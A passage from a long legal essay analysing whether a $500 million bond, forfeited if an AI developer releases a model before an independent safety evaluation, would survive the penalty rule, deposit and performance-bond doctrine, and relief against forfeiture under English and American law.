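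Lake River had expected a profit of $107,000 if Carborundum kept its promise. Posner worked out what it would make if Carborundum broke the promise at different stages:

| Share shipped before the breach | Lake River's profit with the clause | Compared with the expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $444,000 | More than 4 times |
| 55 percent (as happened) | $260,000 | Almost 2.5 times |
| 90 percent | $141,000 | About 1.3 times |

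A breach at any stage would have left Lake River better off than performance, because the clause paid it for bagging powder that never arrived without deducting the cost it saved. Posner held that the clause was a penalty, but Lake River could still claim ordinary damages, about $89,000 on his figures. On this kind of accounting, the charity's whole $500 million would be a windfall, since it expected no profit from the developer's compliance.

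American courts had long been hostile to clauses that made a single sum payable for breach of any of several promises of varying importance. In 1977, Goetz and Scott reported in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* that courts "universally refused enforcement" of such clauses. They thought this unfortunate, because parties may sensibly set one sum for several uncertain risks instead of negotiating each one. In England, a sum that is extortionate for one breach may also become uncollectable for all of them.

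A formula can also fail if it tracks the wrong thing. Daily Journal's *Liquidated Damages Clauses* describes a 2007 California case about a 10 percent late fee that came to $614.67 on one missed payment and $77,614.67 on another. The court held that the fee was not a reasonable attempt to estimate the lender's administrative costs, which presumably don't rise in proportion to the payment. A bond set at 1 percent of the developer's revenue would have a similar defect, since it would grow with the company and not with the danger. The article also describes a court refusing to enforce a lease term that made a landlord owe $2,500 for each day of delay, with no end date.

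The parties in the running example could set the forfeiture by the day, with a cap. If a three-week head start is worth $200 million, each day is worth about $9.5 million, and with p at 0.5 the forfeiture has to be at least $19 million a day. They might choose $20 million a day up to $500 million, a cap the developer would reach on the 25th day. A developer that released three weeks early would owe $420 million, while one that released a day early because it misread the date would owe only $20 million.

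A daily rate makes sense if the developer can switch the model off. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. Most of the danger then exists from the first day, so the full $500 million is easier to defend. The contract could apply the daily rate to a model that customers use through the developer's servers and the full sum to published weights.

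### The case for enforcing penalties

The UK Supreme Court noted in *Cavendish* that some people would abolish the penalty rule while others would extend it. Posner was closer to the first group. He doubted that the rule made sense for large companies, but he applied it because a federal court had to follow Illinois law and Illinois courts refused to enforce penalties.

In Lake River v. Carborundum, Judge Posner argued that a penalty clause makes a promise more believable. By agreeing to pay the full price even if it shipped nothing, Carborundum showed that it meant to ship. A safety bond could work the same way. Posting $500 million costs little for a developer that intends to wait but is very expensive for one that intends to release early, so outsiders learn something from a developer's willingness to sign. They learn much less if everyone expects a court to strike the bond down, because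 a developer that intends to release early can then sign it too.

Goetz and Scott made a different argument, based on losses that a court would not count. They imagined a fanatical basketball fan who hires a bus to take himself and 24 friends to a championship game. The usual price is $500, but he offers $1,000 in return for a promise to pay him $10,000 if the bus fails to get them there, because he would consider missing the game a $10,000 loss. A court would probably call the $10,000 a penalty, even though both sides wanted the deal.

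The fan could perhaps buy insurance elsewhere, but the bus company can usually provide it more cheaply because it controls the maintenance. Suppose a $50 service cuts the chance of a breakdown from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the company would owe $1,000 in ordinary damages for a breakdown, the service saves it an expected $10 and isn't worth doing. If it would owe $11,000, the service saves an expected $110 and is worth doing. Similarly, a developer has far more control over an early release than any insurer does.

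Like the fan, the charity values the evaluation more than it can prove. But the fan pays an extra $500 for his protection, while the charity pays nothing.

Goetz and Scott group *City of Rye* with *Muldoon v. Lynch*, an 1885 California case about a widow who had ordered an $18,788 monument for her husband's grave. The builder had agreed to pay $10 for each day of delay. The court accepted that finishing on time might have been "of great comfort and consolation" to her, but it refused to enforce the clause because she could show no financial loss. She seems to have had no other way to protect what she cared about.

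*An Austrian Perspective on the Law of Liquidated Damages* (Wang, 2012) argues that courts should enforce every such clause. It relies on the Austrian school of economics' principle that value is subjective and cannot be measured objectively. If that is right, a judge has no sound basis for deciding that $500 million exceeds what the evaluation is worth to the charity. But the argument would also justify enforcing a careless or absurd sum.

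In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson wrote about hostages, assets that one party puts at risk to support an exchange. He was mainly concerned with parties that make specialized investments in their relationship and would lose them if it failed. His analysis fits the bond among four rival developers better than the charity's bond, because each rival gives up sales while it waits and relies on the others to do the same, whereas the charity may have invested nothing.

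Williamson also saw that the holder might be tempted to seize a valuable hostage. A hostage is safer if it matters to the giver but is worth little to the holder. Cash is a poor choice in this respect, since $500 million is worth as much to the charity as to the developer.

### Oppression, error and wasteful performance

Defenders of the penalty rule say it protects people from oppression. Goetz and Scott accept that this made sense in the fifteenth century, when courts had few ways to deal with fraud. They see no need for a separate rule about large sums now that courts can refuse to enforce a contract because of fraud, duress or grossly unfair bargaining. They would still presume a clause is unfair in the kinds of cases where one side often can't judge the risk, but that presumption wouldn't cover a large AI developer with its own lawyers.

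They also point out that courts readily enforce sums that are far too low. In 1933 the House of Lords upheld damages of £20 a week for delay, although both sides must have known that the real loss would be much greater. This comparison is less damaging to the rule than it looks, because English judges also scrutinize clauses that exclude liability, which Lord Diplock called "penalty clauses in reverse". According to Worthington, judges let parties decide freely what to promise but intervene more when parties replace the law's usual remedies with their own.

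Error is a more serious concern for a safety bond. People tend to be too confident that they will keep their promises, so they agree to harsh terms they never expect to face. A developer might sign when it is well ahead of its rivals and find a year later that a three-week delay could put it behind. But the bond exists to overcome the temptation this creates, so it would be strange to release the developer for underestimating it. Mistakes about things the developer can't control, such as a disputed test score, are more excusable, and the contract can deal with those separately.

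The third objection is that a penalty can make someone keep a promise that is no longer worth keeping. Posner gave the example of a breach that would cost one party $12,000 and earn the other $20,000. Under ordinary damages, the breaching party pays $12,000 and keeps $8,000, so nobody is worse off. Under a $25,000 penalty, that party performs the contract instead, and the $8,000 gain is lost.

Goetz and Scott reply that the parties can renegotiate. They adapt a real case in which a county ordered a bridge and then cancelled the road leading to it. In their version, the bridge is now worth only $1,000 to the county, building it would lose the company $15,000, and the company owes $20,000 if it stops. The company would rather build the bridge than pay the $20,000. But both sides would be better off if the company paid the county, say, $8,000 to be released from the contract.

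The developer could likewise pay the charity for a waiver if the evaluation became pointless. But selling waivers would make the charity look more interested in collecting fees than in protecting the public. The two sides might also agree on a waiver that suits them both and endangers everyone else.

The prospect of a large payment also gives the beneficiary a reason to provoke a breach. The county would rather collect $20,000 than have a bridge worth $1,000. A charity that controlled the evaluator could delay the report until the developer lost patience. Goetz and Scott would deny payment to a beneficiary that induced the breach, but inducement may be hard to prove. Choosing an evaluator that the charity doesn't control is simpler.

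The argument about wasteful performance is weaker against safety bonds because it assumes that ordinary damages already deter breaches that do more harm than good. That is roughly true if the other party bears the loss, but here strangers bear it and the charity's damages are zero. If the expected public harm is $1 billion and the developer gains $200 million, an early release makes society $800 million worse off, and ordinary contract damages do nothing to stop it. If the expected harm is $10 million, the argument is much stronger, because the bond prevents a release whose benefits may well exceed its risks.

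Courts could also reduce an excessive sum instead of refusing to enforce it. *A theory of efficient penalty* argues that this should be a court's first response. Reducing the sum would spare the charity the risk of getting either everything or nothing, but it might not improve deterrence. If a judge were 90 percent likely to award a reduced sum of $200 million, the developer would expect to lose $180 million, less than it gains by releasing early. A 50 percent chance of losing the full $500 million would deter it more, because its expected loss would be $250 million.

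### How often courts strike these clauses down

Aline's guide gives counts from what it calls the leading study, which is probably Marquard's. California courts refused to enforce 25 of 59 challenged clauses, or 42 percent, in decisions from May 2008 to August 2019. New York courts refused to enforce 42 of 66, or 64 percent, from February 2013 to September 2019.

The New York figure is doubtful because Marquard found no significant difference between the two states, and a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance in samples of this size. The guide may have reversed the count. If New York courts enforced 42 clauses and refused 24, they refused 36 percent, which would fit Marquard's finding.

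Worthington writes that courts in the UK and Australia rarely accept that a clause is a penalty, and that the argument failed in the vast majority of leading cases. Exceptions include a 1993 decision ordering the return of a 25 percent deposit. Worthington gives no overall count, and leading cases aren't a random sample of disputes.

None of these figures is a good estimate of p for the $500 million bond, because parties seldom litigate a plainly valid clause, and most of the clauses they do litigate protect someone who expected to lose money. *Formal and Operative Rules in Overliquidation Per Se Cases* (Olazábal 2004) is the most relevant research. It examines American cases where the innocent party turned out to have lost nothing. The charity would have trouble with both steps the paper recommends: judging the sum only by what the parties could foresee at signing, and then asking separately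 whether awarding it would be fair when there was no loss.

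## Does it help to hand over the money in advance?

A safety bond deters less if the developer expects to keep the money after a breach. A drafter might therefore secure the money in advance, through an escrow account, a deposit paid to the charity or a bank's promise to pay. This changes who has to sue and who goes without the money in the meantime. But if the sum is a penalty, the developer can usually recover it, less any loss the charity can prove.

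### Money left as security

In *Commissioner of Public Works v Hills* (1906), the government of the Cape of Good Hope had held back a percentage of what it owed a railway contractor. Under the contract, he would forfeit this money "as and for liquidated damages" if he broke his promises. The government already had the money, so it didn't need a court to collect it. The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, still treated the forfeiture as a penalty and let the government keep only enough to cover its proven loss.

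The UK Supreme Court relied on *Hills* in *Cavendish* when it said that a sum paid over as security can still be a penalty. An English judge would therefore ask whether the $500 million was out of all proportion to the charity's legitimate interest, wherever the money was held.

### The exception for customary deposits

English law has long let a seller of land keep the buyer's deposit if the buyer fails to complete the purchase, even if the seller has lost nothing. The custom goes back at least to Roman law, under which a buyer might hand over a ring to show that he was serious. A drafter could try to use this exception to the penalty rule by calling the $500 million a deposit.

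A 1993 Privy Council decision, reported in Estates Gazette's *Workers Trust & Merchant Bank Ltd v Dojap Investments Ltd*, makes it difficult to rely on advance payment. In October 1989 a Jamaican bank auctioned a property for J$11.5 million and took a 25 percent deposit, J$2,875,000. The buyer had 14 days to pay the balance and offered it in full, with interest, a week late, but the bank had already cancelled the sale and kept the deposit.

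Lord Browne-Wilkinson admitted that the exception for deposits is anomalous. A true deposit can work as a penalty that the law permits, so no principle separates a reasonable deposit from an unreasonable one. He relied instead on custom, which set the usual deposit at 10 percent, "without logic but by long continued usage". A seller who wanted more had to show special circumstances. The Jamaican bank could not, so it had to repay the deposit with 12 percent interest, less any damage it could prove.

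Jamaica's Court of Appeal had let the bank keep 10 percent and return 15 as a compromise. The Privy Council refused to allow this, because the bank had never asked for a 10 percent deposit and so had no right to one. Likewise, if a judge refused to let the charity keep $500 million, it couldn't offer to keep $100 million instead.

The bank had also pointed out that deposits of 15 to 50 percent were common at Jamaican bank auctions. The Privy Council gave this no weight, because otherwise powerful sellers could escape the penalty rule by all demanding similarly large deposits. If every AI safety charity adopted a standard $500 million bond, the developer would rely on the same reasoning. The charity could answer that the default rates in *Houssein* came from competing lenders and helped the judge, but a handful of charities would not form a very competitive market.

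More basically, a deposit is part of a price, and the charity isn't selling anything. A developer might buy $5 billion of computing power, and the supplier could take the customary 10 percent deposit of $500 million. But that deposit would secure the purchase, not the developer's promise to wait for a safety report. The Privy Council objected that the Jamaican bank had set its deposit partly to cover taxes, which had nothing to do with encouraging the buyer to perform.

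The contract's label for the payment makes no difference here either. In *Union Eagle Ltd v Golden Achievement Ltd* (1997), a Privy Council judgment on a Hong Kong land sale, the contract described the deposit "as and for liquidated damages (and not a penalty)". The judges still treated it as an ordinary deposit and did not ask whether it matched the seller's loss.

A payment that fails to qualify as a deposit might still be enforceable on another ground. *Workers Trust* was decided before *Cavendish*, and the bank in Jamaica had only a seller's ordinary interest in being paid. If the charity can show a legitimate interest that justifies $500 million, it probably doesn't need the exception for deposits.

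### Instalments already paid

Courts treat money differently if the recipient has already earned it as part of a price. In *Stockloser v Johnson* (1954), a man was buying quarry machinery by instalments and using it while he paid. When he missed a payment, the seller took back the machinery and kept the earlier instalments, as the contract allowed. The Court of Appeal held that, on the facts, this was not a penalty.

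The judges disagreed about what they could have done if it had been one. Lords Justices Somervell and Denning thought a court could order the seller to repay the money. Lord Justice Romer thought it could only give more time to a buyer who was ready to perform. The Privy Council left that disagreement unresolved in *Workers Trust*, because it did not arise for a security deposit.

In a passage of *Else v Parkland* (1994) that the UK Supreme Court later quoted, Lord Justice Hoffmann said the penalty rule can apply where "money has been deposited as security for due performance". It does not apply to instalments that have become the seller's absolute property, although a court may have a separate power to grant relief against forfeiture.

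The developer could pay the charity $500 million in instalments, but the charity would have to be selling something, as the owner of the machinery was. If the charity promises to return the money to a developer that waits for the report, the payments look like security. If it promises nothing in return, the developer has made a donation and has no financial reason to wait. An evaluator has a stronger claim to its money, because it can keep the fees it has already earned for testing even if the developer then ignores its advice, but those fees would be far less than $500 million.

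### A bank that pays first

A bank can promise to pay the charity as soon as the charity sends a demand in the agreed form. This promise is usually called a performance bond or demand guarantee. The developer keeps its cash in the meantime, but agrees to reimburse the bank for any payment. An English court will almost never stop the bank from paying without clear evidence of fraud, because international trade depends on such promises being as reliable as cash.

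*CR Construction (UK) Company Limited v Barclays Bank PLC* (2026), a High Court decision, shows how little a contractor can do to stop payment. A property company had ended a contract for 634 homes in Manchester and demanded £2,475,441.02 in liquidated damages from Barclays. The contractor disputed the delay, the damages and the termination, and asked the court to block payment. Judge Stephen Davies refused because nobody alleged fraud. He noted that such an order might have lasted for years while the parties argued. By the time he ruled, a second bank had paid Barclays under a back-up guarantee, and the contractor's parent company had reimbursed that bank.

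To claim on the bond in that case, the property company had to support its demand with either a ruling against the builder or a certificate of breach that purported to be countersigned by its agent under the building contract. A safety bond could similarly require the evaluator to certify that the developer had released the model before receiving a report. This would protect the developer against an invented breach without requiring the charity to prove a loss.

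#### A $484 million demand

A developer might instead ask the court to stop the charity from making the demand. The nearest precedent involves almost the same sum as the running example. In *TTSJV W.L.L. & Ors v BapCo Refining B.S.C. (Closed)* (2026), an international consortium had agreed to modernize a Bahraini oil refinery for $4.211 billion. The owner, BapCo, claimed $484,406,323 in liquidated damages for delay, the most the contract allowed. On 21 May 2026 it demanded that sum from HSBC under a performance guarantee.

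The consortium went to the High Court the next day because HSBC might pay before the Eid holiday. It argued that the damages were a penalty, since BapCo could run the refinery and keep the revenue while still charging in full for delay. Mr Justice Pepperall refused to stop the demand. The consortium had to establish clearly that the contract prevented BapCo from making the demand, and a strongly arguable case was not enough.

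He thought the clause was at most arguably a penalty. Deciding whether it was one would require evidence about BapCo's interest in having the whole refinery finished and about whether the sum was proportionate, which nobody could assess properly at an urgent hearing. An AI developer would have the same difficulty, since a day would hardly be enough for a judge to weigh the evidence on whether $500 million is extravagant. The developer would have to pay first and argue afterwards that the clause was a penalty.

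A developer could avoid this by negotiating stricter terms at the start. English courts enforce a clear promise not to make a demand without, for example, someone's written consent. The developer could insist that the charity make no demand until an arbitrator has found a breach and upheld the sum, but the charity would then lose most of the benefit of having a bank involved.

### Repayment after the bank has paid

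The leading case on what happens next is *Cargill International SA v Bangladesh Sugar & Food Industries Corporation* (1997), in the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. Cargill, a commodities trader, sold 12,500 tonnes of sugar to a Bangladeshi state corporation and provided a bank bond for $526,273.15, a tenth of the price. The sugar arrived late, on a ship the buyer said was too old. Cargill argued that the buyer had lost nothing, because the market price of sugar had fallen.

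The trial judge assumed that Cargill had broken the contract. He held that the buyer could demand the full sum even if it had lost nothing, but could keep only as much as it had lost. The Court of Appeal agreed. Lord Justice Potter explained that the bond already gave the buyer a solvent source of payment and quick access to cash without proof of damage. He called a later accounting between the parties a "necessary corrective". Lord Justice Staughton admitted that his sympathies lay with the buyer, a state corporation.

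The contract described the bond as "liable to be forfeited" if Cargill broke any term. The judges did not think this was clear enough to let the buyer keep a surplus. They read "forfeited" to mean the buyer's right to demand money from the bank, not its final rights against Cargill.

If the contract had clearly let the buyer keep the money without suffering any loss, the question would have been whether that right was a penalty. The trial judge said he would have held that it was. The buyer argued that the penalty rule should not disturb a well-recognized arrangement involving a bank. Potter thought the argument might have force but did not decide the point.

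#### If the underlying clause is valid

The charity in the example wants to keep $500 million even though it lost nothing. If its contract with the developer says only that the bond will be "forfeited", *Cargill* suggests that the charity must give back everything above its loss. The contract should therefore state that an early release creates a debt of $500 million, that the charity may keep this sum whatever its loss, and that the bank's bond secures the debt.

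No English decision seems to directly address whether the charity could then keep all of the money, but it probably could if the clause passes the *Cavendish* test. Under the accounting rule, a beneficiary must return what it was not owed. In a 2005 case about a wheat shipment, described in ICC's *2005 LC Case Summaries*, the judge reasoned that the buyer had obtained "an amount that is not due". In a 2023 dispute over storage charges for contaminated oil, both sides accepted that the buyer had to return anything beyond what the contract had made payable. Gateley's *What happens if there is an overpayment on a performance bond?* (2024) reports that the buyer had received $2.094 million, was owed $1.062 million and had to repay the difference. If $500 million is validly due, the charity would have nothing to repay. Making it repay money it was owed would leave a charity with a bank bond worse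 off than one with only the developer's promise.

The Singapore High Court's *Pun Serge v Joy Head Investments Ltd* (2010) is the most difficult case for the charity. A buyer of company shares completed six days late, and the seller collected S$1 million under a bank bond. The contract let the seller keep the money "for its sole benefit", but the judge ordered the seller to repay it all with interest because the seller had suffered no loss. She regarded a later accounting as inherent in every performance bond, and held that this safeguard stopped the bond provisions from being a penalty.

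An English court need not reach the same conclusion. Another clause in the Singapore contract waived the S$1 million if the sale went through, as it eventually did. The judge also applied the older penalty test and counted deterrence against the seller, which is no longer required after *Cavendish*. Still, a drafter shouldn't assume that "sole benefit" is enough.

#### The developer's claim is only a debt

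If the charity has to repay, the developer can sue on an implied term of their contract. The judge in the wheat case treated the surplus as a debt and was inclined to think it becomes due once an agreement or a judgment establishes the overpayment. He ordered the buyer to repay $807,580.45 of the $908,250 it had received. The order came at least seven years after the buyer collected the money.

The money may also be gone. Fenwick Elliott's *Wuhan Guoyu Logistics Group Co Ltd v Emporiki Bank of Greece SA* explains that the Court of Appeal refused to treat money paid under a demand bond as held on trust for the payer. If the charity had spent the $500 million on research grants and become insolvent, the developer would probably have to share whatever was left with the charity's other creditors. The developer should ask for a clause requiring the charity to keep the money in a separate trust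 account until the dispute is over.

### The American cases

In the US, advance payment helps most when a statute or a reasonable estimate of loss already supports the forfeiture. The Supreme Court of California's *Petrovich v. City of Arcadia* (1950) illustrates how much can depend on the wording. Petrovich bid $347,129.40 to build sewers and gave the city a $37,500 bond to guarantee that he would sign the contract if he won. His bid was the lowest of six, almost $70,000 below the next. He tried to withdraw, saying that he had left out $55,448.06 worth of pipe fittings, but the trial court did not accept that this was an innocent error.

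The city claimed the full $37,500 but recovered nothing. It had abandoned the project without seeking new bids and showed no loss. Its form let bidders submit either a cashier's check or a bond. The form provided that a check "shall be forfeited", but for a bond it provided only that the surety's liability "will be established". The majority read the second phrase as a guarantee of actual damages. Even if the parties had meant to fix damages, California law then required the city to show that its loss was hard to calculate, and it had not done so.

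Justice Carter, dissenting, found it absurd that the city could keep a check but not collect on a bond when it had offered the two as equivalents. His complaint has some merit, but the majority based its distinction on the words of forfeiture, not on who held the money. In 1949, California's legislature had already required cities of this type to take bid security and made that security forfeitable.

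In the more recent *Kelly v. Marx*, house sellers in Massachusetts kept a deposit even though they had suffered no loss. The case does not help the charity much, because those sellers could reasonably have feared a loss when they signed, since house prices can fall. The charity had no such fear, and holding the $500 million in escrow would not change that.

### Where the $500 million ends up

The following table assumes that English law applies, that the developer released its model three weeks early, and that the charity lost nothing. In each case the developer must show that the sum is a penalty.

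| Arrangement | Who has the money on the day of release | Who has to sue | What happens if the clause is penal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare promise to pay | The developer | The charity, which must prove the breach | The developer keeps the money |
| Escrow, released by agreement or court order | The escrow agent | Usually the charity, which must prove the breach | The agent returns the money to the developer |
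| Escrow, released on the evaluator's certificate | The escrow agent, then the charity | The developer | The charity repays the money |
| Deposit paid to the charity | The charity | The developer, although the charity must justify any claim to a customary deposit | The charity repays the money with interest |
| Bank bond payable on demand | The bank, then the charity | The developer | The charity repays the money as a debt |

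If the charity had suffered a small loss, it could keep or recover that amount in every row, but it would have to prove the loss. If the clause is valid, the charity should end up with the $500 million in every row.

A developer might find it easier to freeze money in escrow than to stop a bank from paying. The strict rule in the bank cases protects confidence in banks' promises, and an escrow agent makes no such promise of its own. A judge would more likely ask the usual questions for a temporary order: whether there is a serious issue to decide, whether damages would repair the harm of a wrong decision, and which side would suffer more from waiting. A charity's plan to spend the money immediately would count against it on the second question.

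Handing over the money in advance can deter the developer somewhat even if the charity eventually has to repay it. Suppose the charity holds the $500 million for three years, and a court then orders it to repay the money with 5 percent simple interest. A developer that could have earned 15 percent a year elsewhere is about $150 million worse off. That is less than the $200 million it might gain from an early release, but much more than it would lose under a bare promise that a court refused to enforce. The charity also takes a risk, because it would owe $75 million in interest, which a small charity could not pay unless it had invested the money safely.

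## When a court may give forfeited property back

Even if an English judge decides that the forfeiture clause is not a penalty, the developer may recover some kinds of property by asking for relief against forfeiture.

A judge considering relief looks at what has happened since the breach. The clean report could therefore help the developer a great deal, though it hardly matters to the penalty argument. An internal email about beating a rival to market would hurt the developer's case.

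Relief is also discretionary, whereas a judge must refuse to enforce a penalty. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Cavendish* that if a tenant can't or won't meet the judge's terms for saving a lease, the landlord usually keeps the property.

### The factors in Shiloh Spinners

The modern test comes from *Shiloh Spinners v Harding* (1973). Shiloh had transferred part of its leased premises but kept a right to take that part back if the new owner failed to maintain fences and protect the neighbouring buildings. Harding later acquired the property, demolished much of it and neglected those duties. The House of Lords held that a court could relieve him from forfeiture, but refused because his breaches were wilful and substantial.

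Lord Wilberforce's speech gives a judge five things to consider. The first two decide whether relief is possible, and the others whether it is appropriate:

- The aim of the clause. The main object of the bargain must be to secure a stated result, with the forfeiture added as security for it.
- Whether the court can still bring about that result when the case reaches it.
- The conduct of the party asking for relief, and in particular whether it broke the contract wilfully.
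- The gravity of the breach.
- The gap between the value of the forfeited property and the damage the breach caused.

He also warned that equity expects people to keep their bargains and "will not let them buy their way out by uncovenanted payment". A developer that releases early and then offers to pay the charity's loss could easily be doing that.

Forfeited rights can be worth far more than the missed payment. *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v Vauxhall Motors Ltd* (Briggs, 2019) concerned a licence that let a car factory drain water across the canal company's land forever for £50 a year. Vauxhall missed the payment due in October 2013. The canal company gave it 28 days' notice the following February and ended the licence when Vauxhall still didn't pay. The lost rights were worth more than £300,000 a year, at least 6,000 times the missed payment.

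The trial judge restored the licence, and two higher courts upheld his order. In the UK Supreme Court, the canal company no longer disputed that he had used his discretion properly. It argued only that he had no power to grant Vauxhall relief. Goudie (2019), in *Equitable relief from forfeiture*, calls the late payment inadvertent, and inadvertence would have helped Vauxhall under the third factor.

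### Which assets a court can restore

English courts can grant relief against forfeiture only for proprietary or possessory rights, meaning ownership of something, a lesser legal interest in it, or a right to possess and control it. They do not grant relief for the loss of purely contractual rights.

The limit comes from *The Scaptrade* (1983). A company had hired a ship under a time charter, under which the owner's crew sailed it where the company directed. The company paid late and the owner withdrew the ship. Lord Diplock held that no court could relieve the company, because it had never had possession of the ship. It had bought a service, and English courts don't order people to keep providing services. He added that the owner needed prompt payment to cover wages and insurance, so the right to withdraw was not just security for the money.

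Later judges extended relief well beyond land, but they kept this boundary. In Briggs's account of the cases, relief can cover patents, shares and video equipment on a long finance lease, but it did not cover a contractual right to buy and resell sports shoes. Vauxhall asked the UK Supreme Court to extend relief to every right to use property. Briggs refused, because leaving everything to a judge's discretion would make contracts too unpredictable. Vauxhall still won, because its pipes and chambers gave it enough control of the land to count as possession.

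A safety bond could use assets on either side of the line:

| What the developer stands to lose | Can an English court give relief? | Closest authority |
|---|---|---|
| Shares it has pledged | Yes, in principle | *Çukurova* (2013) |
| Its interest in a patent | Yes, in principle | *BICC v Burndy* (1985) |
| Leased computer hardware | Probably, if the lease lasts for the hardware's useful life. A shorter lease is doubtful | *On Demand* (2002), *Celestial Aviation* (2010) |
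| A contract for cloud computing | Probably not, because it is a service | *The Scaptrade* |
| A bare contractual licence, for example to use software | No | *Sport International* (1984) |
| Money in a separate escrow account | Arguable, if the developer keeps an interest in the fund | *Hills* (1906), by analogy |
| $500 million it has only promised to pay | No | *The Scaptrade* |

The escrow row matters most to the running example and is the least certain. In *Cavendish*, Lord Mance observed that the railway contractor in *Hills* could be seen as having a continuing interest in the money he had lodged as security. But in *Hills* itself the Privy Council applied the penalty rule and did not grant relief. A developer would argue that it still owns the $500 million in escrow until a breach, much as a borrower still has an interest in mortgaged shares. The charity would reply that the developer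 has only a contractual right to repayment if it does not breach. The outcome could depend on the wording of the escrow agreement, so a drafter who wants to exclude relief should avoid saying that the agent holds the money on trust for the developer.

If the developer has only made a promise, it hasn't handed over any property that a court could give back, so its only defence of this kind is the penalty rule.

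The limits of relief are not very clear. UKSC Blog's *Case comment the Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v Vauxhall Motors Ltd* criticises the decision for doing nothing to clarify them, and warns landowners to be careful about granting such rights. Briggs doubted whether a right of possession always has to be indefinite. That matters for AI hardware because a three-year lease might cover most of a chip's useful life, but would not cover most of an aircraft's.

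### Çukurova and the limits of discretion

The most important case on pledged shares is the Privy Council's decision in *Çukurova v Alfa Telecom* (2013), part of a long fight over Turkey's largest mobile phone company. Alfa had agreed to lend $1.352 billion to a company in the Çukurova group and took security over shares that carried control of the phone company. In April 2007 Alfa alleged defaults and took the shares. A month later the borrower offered the full debt with interest. Alfa refused, and the borrower kept the money in escrow for three years.

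The Privy Council held that the borrower should get the shares back if it paid what it owed. The defaults had not been wilful, and the shares had always been worth enough to protect the loan. Alfa was also more interested in controlling the phone company than in being repaid. Returning the shares was still practical because nobody had been free to use them during the litigation.

Levy and Warents (2014) worried in *An offer you can't refuse* that the decision would encourage many more claims for relief and undermine commercial certainty. A charity holding pledged shares has the same worry, because it might wait six years to find out whether it could keep them, and the result would depend partly on how a judge viewed its motives.

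The Court of Appeal has since read *Çukurova* narrowly. In the 2026 appeal in *Houssein*, the family argued that the case had widened equity's power to stop interest on a debt, and that their interest should have stopped when their solicitors offered £1.85 million in the spring of 2021. Lewison (2026), in *Houssein & others v London Credit Ltd & others*, rejected this argument:

- *Çukurova* was about relief against forfeiture. Taking the shares had legally discharged the debt, whereas the family's loan was still outstanding.
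- The majority in *Çukurova* had denied that equity has any "general or open-ended discretion", and had called the facts exceptional.
- Interest had stopped in that case only for the three years when the money was sitting in the escrow account. It started again when the borrower's group took the money back.
- The family had never set any money aside. Their offers depended on loans they had not yet secured and on settling other disputes.

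The family also suggested that a lender loses its interest if it refuses an offer it "should" have accepted, but Lewison found that test too vague.

Lewison quoted his own earlier explanation that a borrower who redeems a mortgage "is allowed to perform his contract, but late". The ruling concerned interest on a loan, so it does not directly govern a safety bond, but it suggests that a developer will need more than a letter proposing talks. The developer should take the model offline at once, keep it offline until the report arrives, and set aside money for the charity's costs.

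That explanation also suggests a useful way to draft the bond: an early release creates a debt of, say, $500 million, and the developer's shares are only security for that debt. If the debt passes the penalty test, performing late means paying the $500 million. A court could then restore the shares in return for the cash, but the developer wouldn't escape the bond. If the contract instead transfers the shares to the charity directly upon an early release, they secure the promise to wait, and the developer can argue that the clean report was late performance.

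### Can one clause face both rules?

In *Jobson v Johnson* (1989), a man bought a large holding in Southend United, an English football club, and agreed to pay by instalments. If he missed one, he had to transfer the shares back for a sum equal to the first instalment, however much he had paid since. He defaulted. He claimed relief against forfeiture, but a judge struck out that claim because he had failed to disclose documents, so he could argue only that the clause was a penalty.

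The Court of Appeal agreed that it was, but offered the seller a choice rather than simply refusing to enforce it. He could have the shares back if an inquiry showed that this would not overcompensate him, or the court could sell them, pay him the overdue instalments with interest, and give the buyer the rest.

In *Cavendish*, Lords Neuberger and Sumption said this remedy was wrong for a penalty, though it would have been "entirely orthodox" for a forfeiture. A penalty clause is unenforceable from the date of signing, so a judge can't enforce part of it on terms that depend on later events. The Court of Appeal had also effectively rewritten the contract by refusing to return the shares unless the seller accepted a different deal. And it had rewarded the buyer for withholding documents, since he did better under the penalty rule than he would have with a claim for relief.

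They did accept that a promise to hand over assets can be a penalty, just as a promise to pay money can. A Scottish court had reached that result in 1885, in a case where a trawler's owner had sold shares in the boat to its skipper on condition that he stayed sober, then refused to hand them over after dismissing him for alleged drunkenness. The skipper got his money back. Putting shares in a safety bond instead of cash therefore doesn't avoid the penalty rule, and it also exposes the charity to a claim for relief.

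The judges disagreed about how far the two rules overlap. Lords Neuberger and Sumption thought that a clause ending a lease or a patent right on breach is a forfeiture and can't be a penalty. They saw force in the view that some other clauses could be both, but left the question open because nobody had argued it fully. Lord Mance said more definitely that a judge should first ask whether the clause is so extravagant that no court would ever enforce it and, if it isn't, then ask whether to relieve the party in breach.

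Lord Mance's approach, which applies the penalty test before considering relief, seems better for a safety bond. A landlord who forfeits a lease takes back something it gave the tenant, but the charity takes property that always belonged to the developer. That looks more like a penalty, so there is little reason to skip the penalty test just because the property is shares. The Court of Appeal's decision in *BICC v Burndy* also gives this approach some support. A company that failed to pay its share of some patent costs had to give up its interest in the patents, and the court considered the penalty argument before turning to relief.

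A charity that holds shares may therefore have to show first that the clause was proportionate when the parties signed, and then that it would be fair to keep the shares after a release that harmed nobody.

### Excusing a condition in the United States

American courts apply a related rule to conditions. Section 229 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts lets a court excuse a failed condition to the extent that enforcing it would cause "disproportionate forfeiture", unless the condition was a material part of the agreed exchange. Under the official commentary, judges should weigh what one side would lose against the risk from which the condition was meant to protect the other side.

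This rule could apply to an escrow in which the developer gets its money back only if it waited for the report. It is less useful for an ordinary promise to pay on breach, where the developer would rely on the penalty rule.

Delaware's Supreme Court applied § 229 in *Thompson Street v Sonova* in April 2025. Sonova had bought a company, and part of the price stayed in escrow to cover later claims against the sellers. Under the merger agreement, Sonova could recover only if it sent proper notice of a claim by a set date. It had to give notice within 30 days of learning of the problem and include all the written evidence it had. The sellers said that Sonova had done neither, and sued to have the money released.

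West's *A Crack in Delaware's Contractarianism* reports that the justices agreed that the notice was a condition and that Sonova might have failed to meet it. But they held that a court could still excuse the failure if the notice requirements were not material and losing the claim would be disproportionate. They reversed the dismissal of the sellers' case and sent it back for the trial court to examine the forfeiture, according to Delaware Litigation.

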